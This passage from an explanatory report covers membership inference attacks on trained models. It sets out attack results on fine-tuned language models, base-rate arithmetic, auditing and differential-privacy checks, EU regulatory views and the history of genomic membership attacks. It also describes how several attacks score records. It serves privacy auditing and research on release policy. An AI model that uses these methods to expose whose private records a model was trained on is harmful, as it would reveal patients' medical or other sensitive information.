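| EZ-MIA: 14% caught at 0.1% FPR | 99% | 59% | 12% |

A match multiplies the odds of membership by TPR divided by FPR, which is 74 in the top row. This raises even odds to 74 to 1, but it raises odds of 1 to 99 only to 74 to 99, which is still less than an even chance.

Even odds do occur in practice. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks (2020)* gives the example of an attacker who knows that someone took part in one of two medical studies and can query a model trained on each study's data. A match would be close to proof and would reveal which of the two conditions the person has.

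The odds would be 1 in 100 if a hospital trained a model on 500 of its 50,000 patients and a thief had a copy of all 50,000 records. The attack in the top row would flag 370 members and 495 other patients. The odds would be 1 in 1,000 if an insurer tested 500,000 customers to find the same 500 people. The attack would flag the same 370, along with 4,995 others.

People flagged by mistake can be harmed too. If the insurer raised premiums for everyone flagged, most of those penalised would be people whose records the hospital never used. A 7% chance that a flagged person's record was used still has some value to an attacker, since it is nearly 70 times the chance the attacker started with. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* similarly concedes that although low precision weakens a claim about any one person, the flagged people may still be worth investigating.

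In the EZ-MIA rows, an attacker who sets a stricter threshold catches far fewer members, but the matches are more reliable. That helps an attacker who would accept any victim, because they can keep only the strongest matches, but one who wants to expose a particular person may get no answer.

All these figures assume that the attacker can set the threshold to give exactly the intended FPR. In Lu and colleagues' tests, an FPR of 1% is about five of 512 non-members, so even the researchers know the rate only roughly. If the true rate were 2%, the 43% in the table would drop to 27%.

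An outsider has to set the attack's threshold using imitation models, and that threshold may not carry over to the target model. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* tested this on image classifiers, using 256 imitation models. When the classifiers were trained with standard precautions against overfitting, thresholds set for an FPR of 0.001% produced an average FPR of 0.033%, with wide variation from model to model. Precision averaged 91% when one candidate in 10 was a member and 67% when one in 100 was. When training also started from a pre-trained model, precision at one in 10 fell to 71%.

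### How well do the attacks work on large language models?

Published results range from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect, largely because researchers attack different stages of training.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of membership inference on pre-trained models, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. Earlier attacks on such models had mostly failed, and it was unclear whether the attacks were too weak or the models leaked little. Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to run the likelihood-ratio attack LiRA at full strength. When they trained each target in the usual way, with one pass over a dataset matched to its size, AUROC stayed below 0.7 and was 0.553 for the largest model.

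Some earlier papers reported AUROCs of about 0.8 on pre-trained models. Hayes and colleagues note that these papers used text from after the model's cut-off date as non-members, so the earlier attacks may have been distinguishing old text from new.

Membership inference works better when a model trains on the same data repeatedly. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter model for ten passes over one dataset, the attack's AUROC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. Alignment training often makes several passes over a small dataset, so it is closer to the high end of this range.

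How much of the model the developer updates matters as well. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models on news articles, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA's small set of added weights. These are the shares of members that EZ-MIA caught at a 1% FPR:

| Model | All weights | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

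LoRA greatly reduces leakage, but the protection shrinks as models grow. Ran and colleagues also found leakage from LoRA. Their attacks reached an AUROC of 0.775 on a Llama-2 model that they had fine-tuned on medical exam questions, using settings chosen to avoid overfitting.

The sceptical case rests partly on the idea that a well-trained model leaks little. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* supports this for images. On one standard dataset, taking precautions against overfitting and starting from a pre-trained model cut the share of members identified at a 0.1% FPR from 10.3% to 0.5%, while accuracy rose from 93.6% to 97.0%. This result probably does not carry over to language models. Ilić and colleagues also started from pre-trained models and kept the version of each that did best on held-out text, yet their fully fine-tuned models still leaked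 heavily.

An attack's result for a single record can also be unstable. Hayes and colleagues retrained the same kind of model with different random seeds and found that many records switched between "member" and "non-member". An attacker who tests one person's record against one model can't easily detect this.

A membership match also doesn't mean that the attacker can extract the text. Of the 1,000 records that Hayes and colleagues found LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training set, 713 were members, but even the most exposed of these would have taken more than 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence. The model was small and had made only one pass over its data, so this is weak evidence about models that have seen a passage many times. Still, it suggests that a better membership attack won't necessarily be a better extraction tool.

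Across these results, the risk is greatest for small, sensitive datasets that a developer has used repeatedly to update a whole model, especially if the developer then publishes the weights. This description seems to fit a hospital's or a start-up's own fine-tuned model better than a large company's pre-training run. Hospitals and start-ups are also less likely to have anyone on staff who follows this research.

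### Evidence of harm outside research

Companies could be harmed as well as patients. *AI Risk Atlas (2025)*, a catalogue of AI risks that draws on IBM's work, lists the risk that a competitor could learn what data a company used, then copy the model or tamper with it. A company that has paid experts to write problems for RLVR might reasonably worry about this, although the competitor would need to have the problems already and would learn only that the company used them.

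These harms are plausible, and experiments show that the attacks behind them can work, but it is much harder to establish how often anyone has carried them out. OpenDP's *Privacy Attacks Repository* catalogues research on dozens of privacy attacks, many with links to code. Each entry gives the kind of data, the attacker's objective and whether the work is theoretical, empirical or applied. There is no field for incidents, so the absence of reported misuse is not evidence of how often misuse happens.

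Even a thorough search that found no incidents would be weak evidence of safety. Someone who attacks a downloaded model leaves no trace with its owner. A person who pays a higher insurance premium because of a match would probably never learn the reason. A lack of reports would be some evidence against visible, large-scale abuse, such as someone publishing lists of names, but hardly any against a few hidden attacks.

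Another reason to expect misuse to be rare is that anyone who holds a patient's full notes often already knows the diagnosis and the hospital. They learn something new from a match only in cases like the HIV example.

### Testing a model before release

Developers can use the same code to find leaks before anyone else does. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted? (2023)* treats this as a separate setting, in which the model's owner both chooses the records and then attacks the model.

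The owner has large advantages over an outsider. It knows which records are members, so it can measure error rates directly and set the threshold on the real model. It has the weights, training settings and remaining data, so its reference models can match the target closely. Base rates also don't matter to it, because it already knows who is in the data and wants to measure how much the model leaks.

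Older attacks can make a model seem safer than it is. On the medical target where Leaky caught 74% of members at a 1% FPR, the plain loss attack caught 1.8%. The best of the 12 older attacks caught 16.4%, using the same eight reference models as Leaky. A hospital that ran only the loss attack would have concluded that its model was safe to publish. This is probably the best argument for releasing new attack code, and it is strongest for RLVR and OPD, where the older methods often miss the leak.

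Developers can run some privacy checks without an attack. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found that LiRA's success closely tracked the ratio of the model's average loss on unseen data to its average loss on the training data. The ratio was 71 for the baseline version of one image classifier and 1.36 for the best-protected version. A developer can compute this ratio in minutes and might use it for SFT. It would probably miss leaks from RLVR and OPD, for the same reason that the loss attack does.

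### Checking a differential privacy claim

A developer who claims differential privacy is making a mathematical promise, and an attack can sometimes show that the promise is false. For any attack, and leaving aside the small allowance for failure, the promise implies

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR}.$$

If a developer claims an ε of 2, no attack should catch more than 7.4% of members at a 1% FPR. If an auditor catches 74% at that rate, with enough test records to rule out luck, then ε must be at least log(74), or about 4.3, and either the developer's proof or the software is wrong. OpenDP's catalogue has several entries on this use of attacks, including *Debugging Differential Privacy* and *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*.

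An attack can disprove a claimed ε but can't confirm it. When Lu and colleagues attacked students with a claimed ε of about 8, they caught at most 2.7% of members at a 1% FPR. That shows only that ε is at least about 1, which is consistent with the claim. No attack could contradict a claim of 8 at that FPR, because an ε of 8 allows an attack to catch every member. To contradict it, an auditor would need a very strong attack at an FPR below 0.034%, and thousands of non-members to measure a rate that low. Claims of a large ε are therefore hard to check, and an auditor with weak tools can't check them.

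### Showing that a developer used someone's data

Data owners, unlike patients, want to prove membership. Peng and colleagues suggest using membership inference to detect unauthorised use of robot demonstrations, which are expensive to record. Writers, news organisations and photo agencies have sued AI companies over training data.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that the attacks can't give reliable evidence in such disputes. To accuse a developer convincingly, the owner has to show that the test would rarely flag this text if the model had not trained on it. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model many times without the text, which nobody outside the developer can do for a large commercial model.

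The usual shortcut for estimating the false positive rate (FPR) is to run the test on other texts that the model can't have seen. Zhang and colleagues give an example of how this goes wrong. Suppose a model that never trained on the owner's text would have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 otherwise, while its loss on every other unseen text is always 1. The owner tests thousands of unseen texts, sees no false positives and concludes that a loss of 0 proves the model trained on their text, even though the true FPR for that text is 50%.

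More careful comparisons also have faults. Texts written after the model's cut-off date differ from older ones in subject and wording. Even a comparison with the same author's unpublished drafts can mislead, because other people quote and discuss the published version, and the model may have trained on their pages without ever seeing the original.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the attacks often flag close neighbours of a true member. The attacks may therefore show that a model has memorised something similar without showing which exact record it saw. In court, a defendant could demonstrate this on other examples to discredit the auditor.

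The argument is strongest for large models with secret training data. For a small fine-tuned model whose settings are known, retraining is practical, and Leaky's reference models come close to what Zhang and colleagues say is missing. But the reference models are trained on different data from the target's, so they only approximate what the target would have been like without the data being tested.

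Zhang and colleagues propose sounder methods. A data owner can watermark the data before releasing it, or get the model to reproduce a long passage that it would almost certainly not produce without having trained on it. The owner can also plant a canary, a random detail that lets them calculate the chance of a false match. Suppose a news agency writes 1,000 versions of a sentence, publishes one at random and keeps the rest secret. Later it ranks all 1,000 by how strongly the model's outputs suggest it trained on them. If the model never trained on the published version, that version has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. More generally, with $N$ versions, its chance of ranking in the top $k$ is at most $k/N$. The owner can calculate this without knowing anything about how the company trained the model.

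Canaries might work for alignment data too. The calculation doesn't depend on which score is used for ranking, so a company that sells RLVR problems could prepare 100 variants of each, sell one and later rank them all with DIBA. Nobody appears to have tested this in the studies of RLVR and OPD. Close variants might be hard to tell apart, which would make the test miss real cases but would not raise the rate of false accusations. If it worked, published attack code would give useful evidence to people who had prepared variants in advance but had no access to the developer's records.

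### Regulators and the PANAME project

European privacy law gives developers a strong reason to show that their models resist membership inference attacks. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU national regulators, explains how this applies to trained models.

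A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, deliberately or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They decide case by case and may consider the model's resistance to state-of-the-art attacks as evidence. In slides for a webinar on the opinion, the EDPB (2025) secretariat listed membership inference among the attacks to test.

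The result of a membership inference test can affect whether the GDPR applies to a model. If a developer breaks the law while training a model but can show that the finished model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, so the earlier breach should not affect that operation. Such a developer has a clear incentive to choose a weak test, so the regulator needs a strong one to check the claim.

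Publishing an attack might change a model's legal position, because it is easier to argue that someone is reasonably likely to use a working script once anyone can download it. The opinion's summary doesn't address this, but it follows naturally from the wording.

France's data protection authority, CNIL, has turned the opinion into practical advice in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), which gives providers a method for working out whether the regulation covers their model. CNIL is also helping to build testing software through PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models), an 18-month project it started in June 2025 with the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital regulation unit PEReN and a research project led by Inria, the national computer science institute. CNIL's *PANAME* announcement describes a shared library of privacy tests, available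 wholly or partly as open source.

CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for volunteers to try the library, says the project was started because the research is scattered and hard for small companies to follow, even public code takes a lot of work to adapt for production, and there is no standard way to write the tests. A paper's repository alone may therefore be of little use to the hospital that most needs it.

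The call invited companies, laboratories and public bodies in the EU to a workshop on 13 April 2026. The library is planned for publication in autumn 2026. On the application form, volunteers state whether they could supply imitation models for the stronger attacks and, if not, whether they lack computing power, code or software. Legitimate users therefore face some of the same obstacles as attackers.

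CNIL also treats the tests as sensitive. Running them on a model that may have been trained on personal data can count as processing personal data under the GDPR. Participants must have obtained their models and data lawfully, work in a secure environment, admit only authorised people and keep a record of what they do. They may not base any decision about an individual on the results.

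## What happened when membership attacks on genetic data were published?

In August 2008, a team of geneticists published a way to tell from a DNA study's group averages alone whether a person had taken part. They had warned the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which took such averages off its public websites four days before the paper came out. Ten years later, NIH made most of them public again because it had decided that the risk to participants was low.

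### How the test worked

Genome-wide association studies compare people with and without a disease to find genetic variants that are more common in one group. They examine single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places in the genome where people often differ by one letter. Researchers used to publish how common each version of a SNP was in each group because they assumed nobody could find one person in an average over hundreds. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that this assumption was wrong. The paper is mostly about forensic uses, such as checking whether a suspect's DNA is in a sample from something many people have touched.

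Call the two versions of a SNP A and B. Everyone has two copies, so one person's frequency of A is 0, 0.5 or 1. The attacker needs this number for the target at many SNPs, along with the frequency of A in the study and in a reference population of similar ancestry. The reference population does the same job as the reference model in an attack on a language model, since it shows roughly what the average would be without the target. At each SNP $j$, the attacker computes

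$$D_j = |Y_j - P_j| - |Y_j - M_j|,$$

where $Y_j$ is the target's frequency, $P_j$ the reference population's and $M_j$ the study's. The result is positive when the target is closer to the study than to the reference population. Here are four invented SNPs:

| SNP | Target | Reference | Study | Distance to reference | Distance to study | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | +0.02 |
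| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.29 | +0.01 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.08 | +0.02 |

The average is +0.01, but four SNPs can easily lean one way by luck. To allow for luck, the attacker divides the average by its standard error:

$$T = \frac{\text{mean}(D)}{\text{SD}(D)/\sqrt{s}},$$

where $s$ is the number of SNPs. Suppose the average is 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.03. With 100 SNPs, $T$ is 1, a score that about one outsider in six would reach by chance. With 10,000 independent SNPs, $T$ is 10, which an outsider would practically never reach.

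In Homer and colleagues' simulations, 10,000 to 50,000 SNPs were enough to detect someone who had contributed between a tenth and a thousandth of the DNA in a mixture. They also tested mixtures of real DNA from two to 231 people. In mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified every contributor with no false positives. In the two-person mixtures, the test also flagged contributors' close relatives, so an attacker could use a parent's DNA to detect a son or daughter in the mixture.

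### Who knew before publication

The researchers alerted NIH the month before the paper appeared, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DNA profiles blocked from public access*. NIH tested the method, began planning its response, and then told two other large data holders, the Broad Institute in Massachusetts and Britain's Wellcome Trust. GenomeWeb News reported this sequence in *Forensic Breakthrough Stirs NIH to Close GWAS Data from Public View* (2008), for which it interviewed David Craig, the geneticist who led the work.

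NIH removed the group averages from the public sections of its two databases on Monday 25 August 2008, according to its fact sheet (NIH, 2008). *Good for Cops, Bad for NIH* (Couzin, 2008) reports that some of the data came down late the week before. By the time the paper came out on Friday 29 August, the Broad Institute and the Wellcome Trust's research consortium had also withdrawn their averages. In effect, this was coordinated disclosure with the publication date as the deadline.

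The withdrawal was incomplete because NIH had no way to get back copies that had already been downloaded. The databases covered more than 60,000 patients, and the Los Angeles Times reported that 140 people or institutions had downloaded the data since January.

NIH did not think an attack was likely. In its fact sheet, NIH said that an attacker would already need a profile of at least 10,000 of the target's SNPs, which few people outside research could produce, and that it knew of no misuse. A match would reveal only that the person was in the dataset, and so whether they belonged to the disease group or the comparison group. That could still be private medical information, and Couzin reported that this worried officials most.

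### What researchers lost

Scientists could still get the averages from NIH, but they had to apply and agree to protect them as carefully as individual patients' data. NIH granted access for a stated purpose and a limited time. Open Access News (2008) carried a report that universities were also considering whether to remove data from their own websites.

Some geneticists immediately objected to the restrictions on the data. *Researchers criticize genetic data restrictions* (Dissent, 2008) relayed a *Nature* report that scientists thought the restrictions were premature and expected them to slow research. A year later, the journal that had published the attack collected five responses in *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009). The Harvard geneticist George Church argued that restrictions would keep out computer scientists and other outsiders, who might have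 the most original ideas. He preferred to recruit volunteers who understood that their data would be public. Martin Bobrow thought controlled access would not be a great obstacle if applying for it stayed easy, and wanted clear legal penalties for anyone who deliberately re-identified a participant.

It is hard to say who was right about how much research was lost, because there is no record of the studies that people never started for lack of data.

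### Ten years to reopen the data

The same collection includes a commentary by the statistician Bruce Weir on two new analyses of the attack. Braun and colleagues found that correlated SNPs, a poorly matched reference population and differences in group size could all affect the test. Visscher and Hill found that the attack works well only with many SNPs or a small study. One person in a study of $N$ people moves the average by about $1/N$, so a study ten times larger needs roughly ten times as many SNPs for the same confidence. Weir still concluded that the numbers supported the decision to restrict access.

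NIH then slowly became less cautious. When researchers published a similar attack on a different kind of genetic data around 2012, NIH took no new precautions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *NIH Unperturbed by New Way of Peering into Personal Genomic Data*. By early 2013, NIH had combined many of the restricted averages into a single collection, described in its *Compilation of Aggregate Genomic Data*. Researchers still had to apply for access and report every year on how they used the data.

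On 20 September 2017, NIH proposed making most of the averages public again and asked for comments in *NIH seeks comment on proposal to update data management of genomic summary* (2017), from its genome institute, NHGRI. But three American university associations favoured keeping controlled access, according to AAU's *Associations Ask NIH to Clarify Policies on Genomic Data Sharing*.

The new policy took effect on 1 November 2018. It made the averages from most NIH-supported studies public, but let institutions keep a study restricted by designating it as sensitive. Institutions had until 1 May 2019 to designate studies already in the databases, according to UC Irvine's *An update to the NIH Policy for the Management of Genomics Summary* (2018).

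In *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, Green (2018) gave NIH's reasons for open access. NIH expected large benefits for research and care, and knew of nobody who had used the averages to match a person to a study except researchers showing that it was possible. It made exceptions for studies where a match would be easier or more damaging, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatised traits.

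The lack of known cases is slightly better evidence here than it would be for a new attack, because journals and other public databases kept publishing similar averages throughout the ten years, giving attackers plenty of material. But, as with attacks on downloaded models, misuse could have gone unnoticed. The attack still worked in 2018. NIH had only changed its judgement of how likely anyone was to use it and how much the restriction hindered research.

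NIH has since moved further in the same direction. Its draft policy of 18 December 2025 would require controlled access for many kinds of human data, including individual genomes, but gives group averages as an example of data that typically should not need it (NIH, 2025).

### The attack on beacons

Other geneticists had meanwhile built genomic beacons, websites that revealed much less than an average would. A user asks whether anyone in the database has a particular letter at a particular place in the genome, and the beacon answers only "yes" or "no". A doctor can use one to find out whether anyone else has a patient's rare mutation. Because beacons gave out no frequencies, people assumed that attacks like the one from 2008 could not work on them.

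A genomic beacon reports whether anyone in its database has a given genetic variant. *Privacy Risks from Genomic Data-Sharing Beacons* (Shringarpure and Bustamante, 2015) showed that an attacker who has a person's genome can use these answers to infer whether that person is in the database. The attacker asks the beacon about variants in the genome and counts the answers. If the genome is in the database, every answer should be "yes", apart from sequencing errors. If it isn't, the beacon will sometimes answer "no", because nobody in the database has that variant.

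Most variants are common enough that someone in a large database will have them, so the attacker has to ask many questions. In *Aftermath of bustamante attack on genomic beacon service*, Al Aziz, Ghasemi and colleagues (2017) calculated that, for a database of 1,092 real genomes, the chance of a "no" for an outsider's variant was about 0.056%, or one in 1,800. After 5,000 questions, an outsider should have had about three "no" answers and a member almost certainly none. Shringarpure and Bustamante had likewise found that 5,000 questions were enough to identify a person in a simulated beacon of 1,000 people, and that 250 were enough for a beacon of 65.

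They also tried a working beacon, and used 1,000 questions to detect a genome from the Personal Genome Project. That project's volunteers agree to make their data public, so the test did not expose someone who expected privacy. By contrast, ADLM's *Privacy Risks in Genome Sharing Network* explains that one beacon held genomes from families with an autistic child, so a match there would reveal autism in the family.

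The operators again knew in advance, but this time the service stayed online. Bustamante told Medical Xpress (2015) that the pair had worked with the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which ran the network, to demonstrate the weakness and change its policies. GA4GH welcomed the paper in *Beacon Project mitigates privacy risks while maximizing value of responsible data sharing*, but called the danger exceptional because the attacker must already have the genome of the target or a close relative. It listed three countermeasures: pooling several beacons so that a match doesn't reveal which database a person is in, limiting how much information a user can extract, and requiring users to get authorisation for some data and promise not to attempt risky queries.

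Operators did not apply these measures everywhere. Two years later, Al Aziz and colleagues wrote that there was still no cap on the number of queries. They opposed tighter access because it would defeat the purpose of a quick, open search, and proposed adding a few deliberately wrong answers instead. *The Portuguese Beacon* (2026) still describes unlimited queries as a way to re-identify people, and notes that attackers have since learned to make the attack more efficient by asking about the rarest variants first. *Beacon Reconstruction Attack* (2025) goes beyond membership and tries to reconstruct the genomes.

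### Comparing a table with a trained model

NIH could respond quickly in 2008 because people got the averages from its websites, which it could close. A developer can also take a model down from a site such as Hugging Face, but anyone who already has a copy can attack it indefinitely or post it somewhere else. NIH had the same problem with its 140 downloads, but the problem could be far larger for a popular model, where most of the exposure may come from copies already in circulation.

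A model that a company runs on its own servers is more like a beacon, because the operator sees the queries and can limit them, require users to log in or change the answers. The text-only version of Leaky, the attack on distilled language models, also needs thousands of queries per record. The beacons' history suggests that companies shouldn't count on query limits until they are in place.

Data holders in 2008 also had an easier choice than model developers do, because they could restrict access to the averages without damaging them, and scientists with a good reason could still apply. Repairing a trained model can require retraining it and may make it less useful.

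### Whether publishing the code mattered

Homer and colleagues published their paper together with a working compiled program that could read raw data from either of the two main brands of DNA chip and run several versions of the test. So nobody can know for certain what would have happened if they had published the method alone.

The software seems to have made little difference to NIH's decision, because NIH closed its databases before either the paper or the program was public. By then, its scientists had already replicated the work. Other statisticians who knew the idea could write the test in an afternoon, since it requires only subtraction, averaging and one division. An attacker would still have needed the target's DNA profile, which the program didn't supply.

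Much the same is true of beacons, where the attacker only has to count answers. Shringarpure and Bustamante's *Simulation data for "Privacy Risks from Genomic Data-Sharing Beacons"* (2015) let other researchers test the attack on simulated people and their relatives without exposing anyone real.

Withholding code would probably do just as little to prevent the simplest attacks on language models, such as flagging records on which the model has a low loss. It might do more against an attack like Leaky, which is much harder to rebuild from a paper, so the genetic cases are a weaker guide there.

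## What do authors release, and what do conferences ask of them?

Researchers who build membership inference attacks nearly always publish their full method, but they differ on whether to release the code. Some post it publicly, some share it only with approved researchers, and others don't mention it in their papers. Conferences press authors to release code and mostly ask about harm in separate questions, so authors largely have to decide for themselves what to do when releasing code could cause harm.

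### Code for people who may already read the data

Peer review led to the clearest example of a restricted release. In 2022, Mireshghallah and colleagues submitted their attack on ClinicalBERT, a model trained on hospital notes, to a venue of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for language technology. A reviewer and a separate ethics reviewer raised concerns about releasing the code. The researchers then changed the paper to say they would not share the code publicly.

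The reviewers' worry was understandable, because the attack had raised AUROC on single notes from 0.66 to 0.90. It reached 0.992 when it combined all of a patient's notes. At a false positive rate of 10%, it found every patient in the test whose notes were in the training data, while the simple loss attack found about half of them.

Under the published condition, the code is available only for research, and only to people who prove that they may use both of the study's datasets, MIMIC-III and i2b2. They do this by forwarding the paper's first author the emails that granted them access. Both datasets contain sensitive medical records, and researchers get access only after agreeing to confidentiality terms and completing training in handling such data.

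This arrangement takes little work, because the authors could rely on vetting that the data's owners had already done. It also adds almost no burden for an honest replicator, who needs the data anyway to repeat the experiment.

The scheme suits other users less well. A hospital that trained a model on its own notes may have no other reason to apply for MIMIC-III, and a routine test before release might not count as research. An approved researcher gets code that should also work on other models of the same type, including those trained on other hospitals' patient records. The scheme also depends on one person's university email address, which may stop working if that person changes jobs.

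The restriction covers only the code. ClinicalBERT is a masked language model, which predicts hidden words and so doesn't give a simple probability for a whole text. The paper's workaround is to hide a random 15% of the tokens, add up the model's loss on them, repeat with other random selections, and average the results. The attacker does the same with a reference model and takes the difference. Both reference models in the study were already public. A competent programmer could rebuild the attack from that description, though it would take some time and testing.

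The ethics review also led the authors to add links to the datasets' terms of use and a passage on defences. They recommend differential privacy, and warn that other measures, such as deleting identifying details from the notes, don't give the same worst-case guarantee. That passage is probably more useful to a hospital about to publish a model than the restriction on the code.

### A restriction beside a public repository

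Liu and colleagues make two statements about releasing DIBA, their attack on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the two are hard to reconcile. In their ethics statement, they promise that any release will follow responsible disclosure practices and be "limited to academic use with appropriate safeguards". In the next section, on open science, they say they provide everything needed to reproduce the results, and they link to a public repository.

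A research-only licence could formally reconcile the two statements, but it wouldn't stop anyone from downloading the files. The ethics statement also doesn't explain what the safeguards are, who counts as an academic user or who would check, so someone who wants to use DIBA at a company or for a regulator can't tell whether they may. The access instructions for the clinical attack are clearer, because they specify which emails to forward.

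The mismatch hardly matters for the lists of members and non-members, which consist of public maths problems. It matters more for the scripts, which people could use on models trained on more sensitive data. Publishing the lists freely and being more careful with the scripts would be reasonable, but the ethics statement contains a single promise for the whole implementation.

Liu and colleagues also describe DIBA inconsistently. In the May 2026 version of the paper, they present it as an auditing framework and at one point call it "a precision auditing tool, not a blind attack", but in the ethics statement they still call it "our attack". They think it is most useful for checking whether the developer of an openly published model trained on data it had no right to use.

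The code can fairly be called either an auditing tool or an attack, since it computes the same score whoever runs it. The label could still affect how a reviewer reacts, because people expect auditing tools to be public and attacks to come with precautions. Anyone judging a release would learn more from the access and data the code requires than from its label. DIBA, for example, is of little use against a company that gives customers only its model's text output.

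### Open code, and code that is hard to find

Public code is common in this field. OpenDP's catalogue links to code for many of the attacks it lists, and Carlini and colleagues posted theirs. Reza Shokri, a co-author of the clinical attack, had also helped write ML Privacy Meter, an open-source library that developers can use to test their own models for leaks. The same researcher can therefore have both an open library and a restricted script, depending on the data and the reviewers involved.

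Some authors publish their code because they want the people whose data was taken to use it. *CDI Copyrighted Data Identification in Diffusion Models* (Dubinski, 2025) describes a public tool for artists, photo agencies and media companies that suspect a developer of training an image generator on their work. The tool combines weak evidence from many of an owner's pictures and runs a statistical test on the total, rather than judging each picture separately. With as few as 70 pictures, an owner can reportedly tell with more than 99% confidence whether a model trained on them.

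A restriction to academic use would defeat the purpose of such a tool, since its intended users are mostly not academics. It also seems less dangerous than a test that works on one record. A patient has one file in a hospital's training set, or a few, while the tool needs dozens of items that belong together. (The 99% is open to Zhang and colleagues' objection that outsiders can't easily measure a test's false positive rate.)

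It is harder to establish whether code exists for PREMIA, the attack on preference training. Feng and colleagues published it at AISTATS 2025, a machine-learning and statistics conference that has authors fill in a checklist. These are some of their answers:

| Item on the checklist | Answer |
|---|---|
| Anonymised source code (optional) | Yes, in the footnotes of the section on the experimental set-up |
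| Code, data and instructions needed to reproduce the main results | Yes |
| New assets, in the supplement or at a web address | Not applicable |
| Consent from the people who provided the data | Not applicable |
| Personal or offensive content | Not applicable |

Judging by its links and checklist answers, PREMIA doesn't count as an open release. The only footnote in its set-up section links to the Stack Exchange dataset, and its appendix links to three general-purpose training libraries, all published by other people. The reviewers may have received the attack code in a supplement, which the checklist allows. But PREMIA answers "not applicable" to the question about new assets, which would be odd if the authors had released new code to everyone.

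That may make little practical difference. PREMIA's score takes two divisions and a subtraction, and the appendix gives the learning rates, batch sizes and other settings for each stage of training. The models and data are public too. Someone could repeat the work with the paper and the three libraries.

Leaky, the attack on on-policy distillation, is a harder case because much of the work is training the reference models. In the main text of their paper, Lu and colleagues don't link any code, say whether they intend to release it, or include an ethics statement, although the introduction uses confidential clinical annotations as its example of what could leak. But the medical records in their experiments were exam questions from a public dataset, so they could publish every split, reference model and checkpoint without exposing a patient.

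### How common is each choice?

For *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) read 80 peer-reviewed papers, published between 2019 and 2024, on attacks and defences in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. For each paper, they recorded whether its authors discussed ethics or misuse, whether its authors reported warning anyone, and whether its authors shared code. If a paper linked to a repository, they checked whether it contained anything.

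Of the 80 papers, 41 did not discuss ethics, about 37% mentioned possible misuse, and none reported coordinated disclosure. In 36% of the papers, there was no usable code because the authors offered none, the link was dead, or the repository held only a description file.

These figures also imply, though Lent and colleagues don't spell it out, that at least 12 papers shared working code without discussing ethics. About 51 papers had usable code, since 36% had none, and 41 papers didn't discuss ethics.

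The survey is only indirect evidence about membership inference. Its search terms covered adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) and attempts to reconstruct data, but not membership inference. It also stops in 2024, before the attacks on RLVR and on-policy distillation. It could record only what authors wrote down, so a team that emailed a company before publishing but didn't mention it would count as having warned nobody.

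The 36% includes both papers whose authors chose to withhold code and papers whose authors didn't maintain it. By the survey's method, the clinical attack would presumably count as having no code, just like a paper with a dead link. The figure therefore measures how often an outsider can't run the code, not how often authors withheld it because they were worried about harm.

Lent and colleagues also found that authors disagree about whether their work can do harm. Some who proposed defences wrote that their work carried no risk or could not be misused, while another team warned that attackers could study its defence to find a way around it. Papers on backdoors mentioned misuse most often and papers on adversarial examples least often. Given this disagreement, an author's statement that a release is safe is weak evidence that it is.

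### Advice to authors

Lent and colleagues recommend releasing working demonstration code where appropriate. They reason that attackers will always find time to rebuild an attack from a paper, while defenders are busy and need something they can run. Authors who don't release code should explain why in the paper. If the code is too dangerous to share, they should also consider whether to publish the finding at all.

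The argument about time comes from ordinary software security. Lent and colleagues cite a report by the security company Rapid7 on widely exploited vulnerabilities, more than half of which were attacked within a day of becoming public. Criminals make money from such flaws, so they have reason to hurry. It is much less clear that anyone is waiting for a new way to test membership. Withholding code may most affect someone with a passing motive, such as a former colleague of the patient, who could run a script but would never write one.

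Unlike an administrator who can install a software patch after an attack becomes public, a hospital can't patch the copies of its model that other people have downloaded. Published attack code therefore does the most good for models that are still being developed.

The suggestion to reconsider the finding itself seems too strict for this field. Hospitals needed to know what the clinical attack showed, regardless of who was allowed to run its code. Earlier researchers had used the loss attack and concluded that models of this type leaked little, but Mireshghallah and colleagues showed that the test had been too weak.

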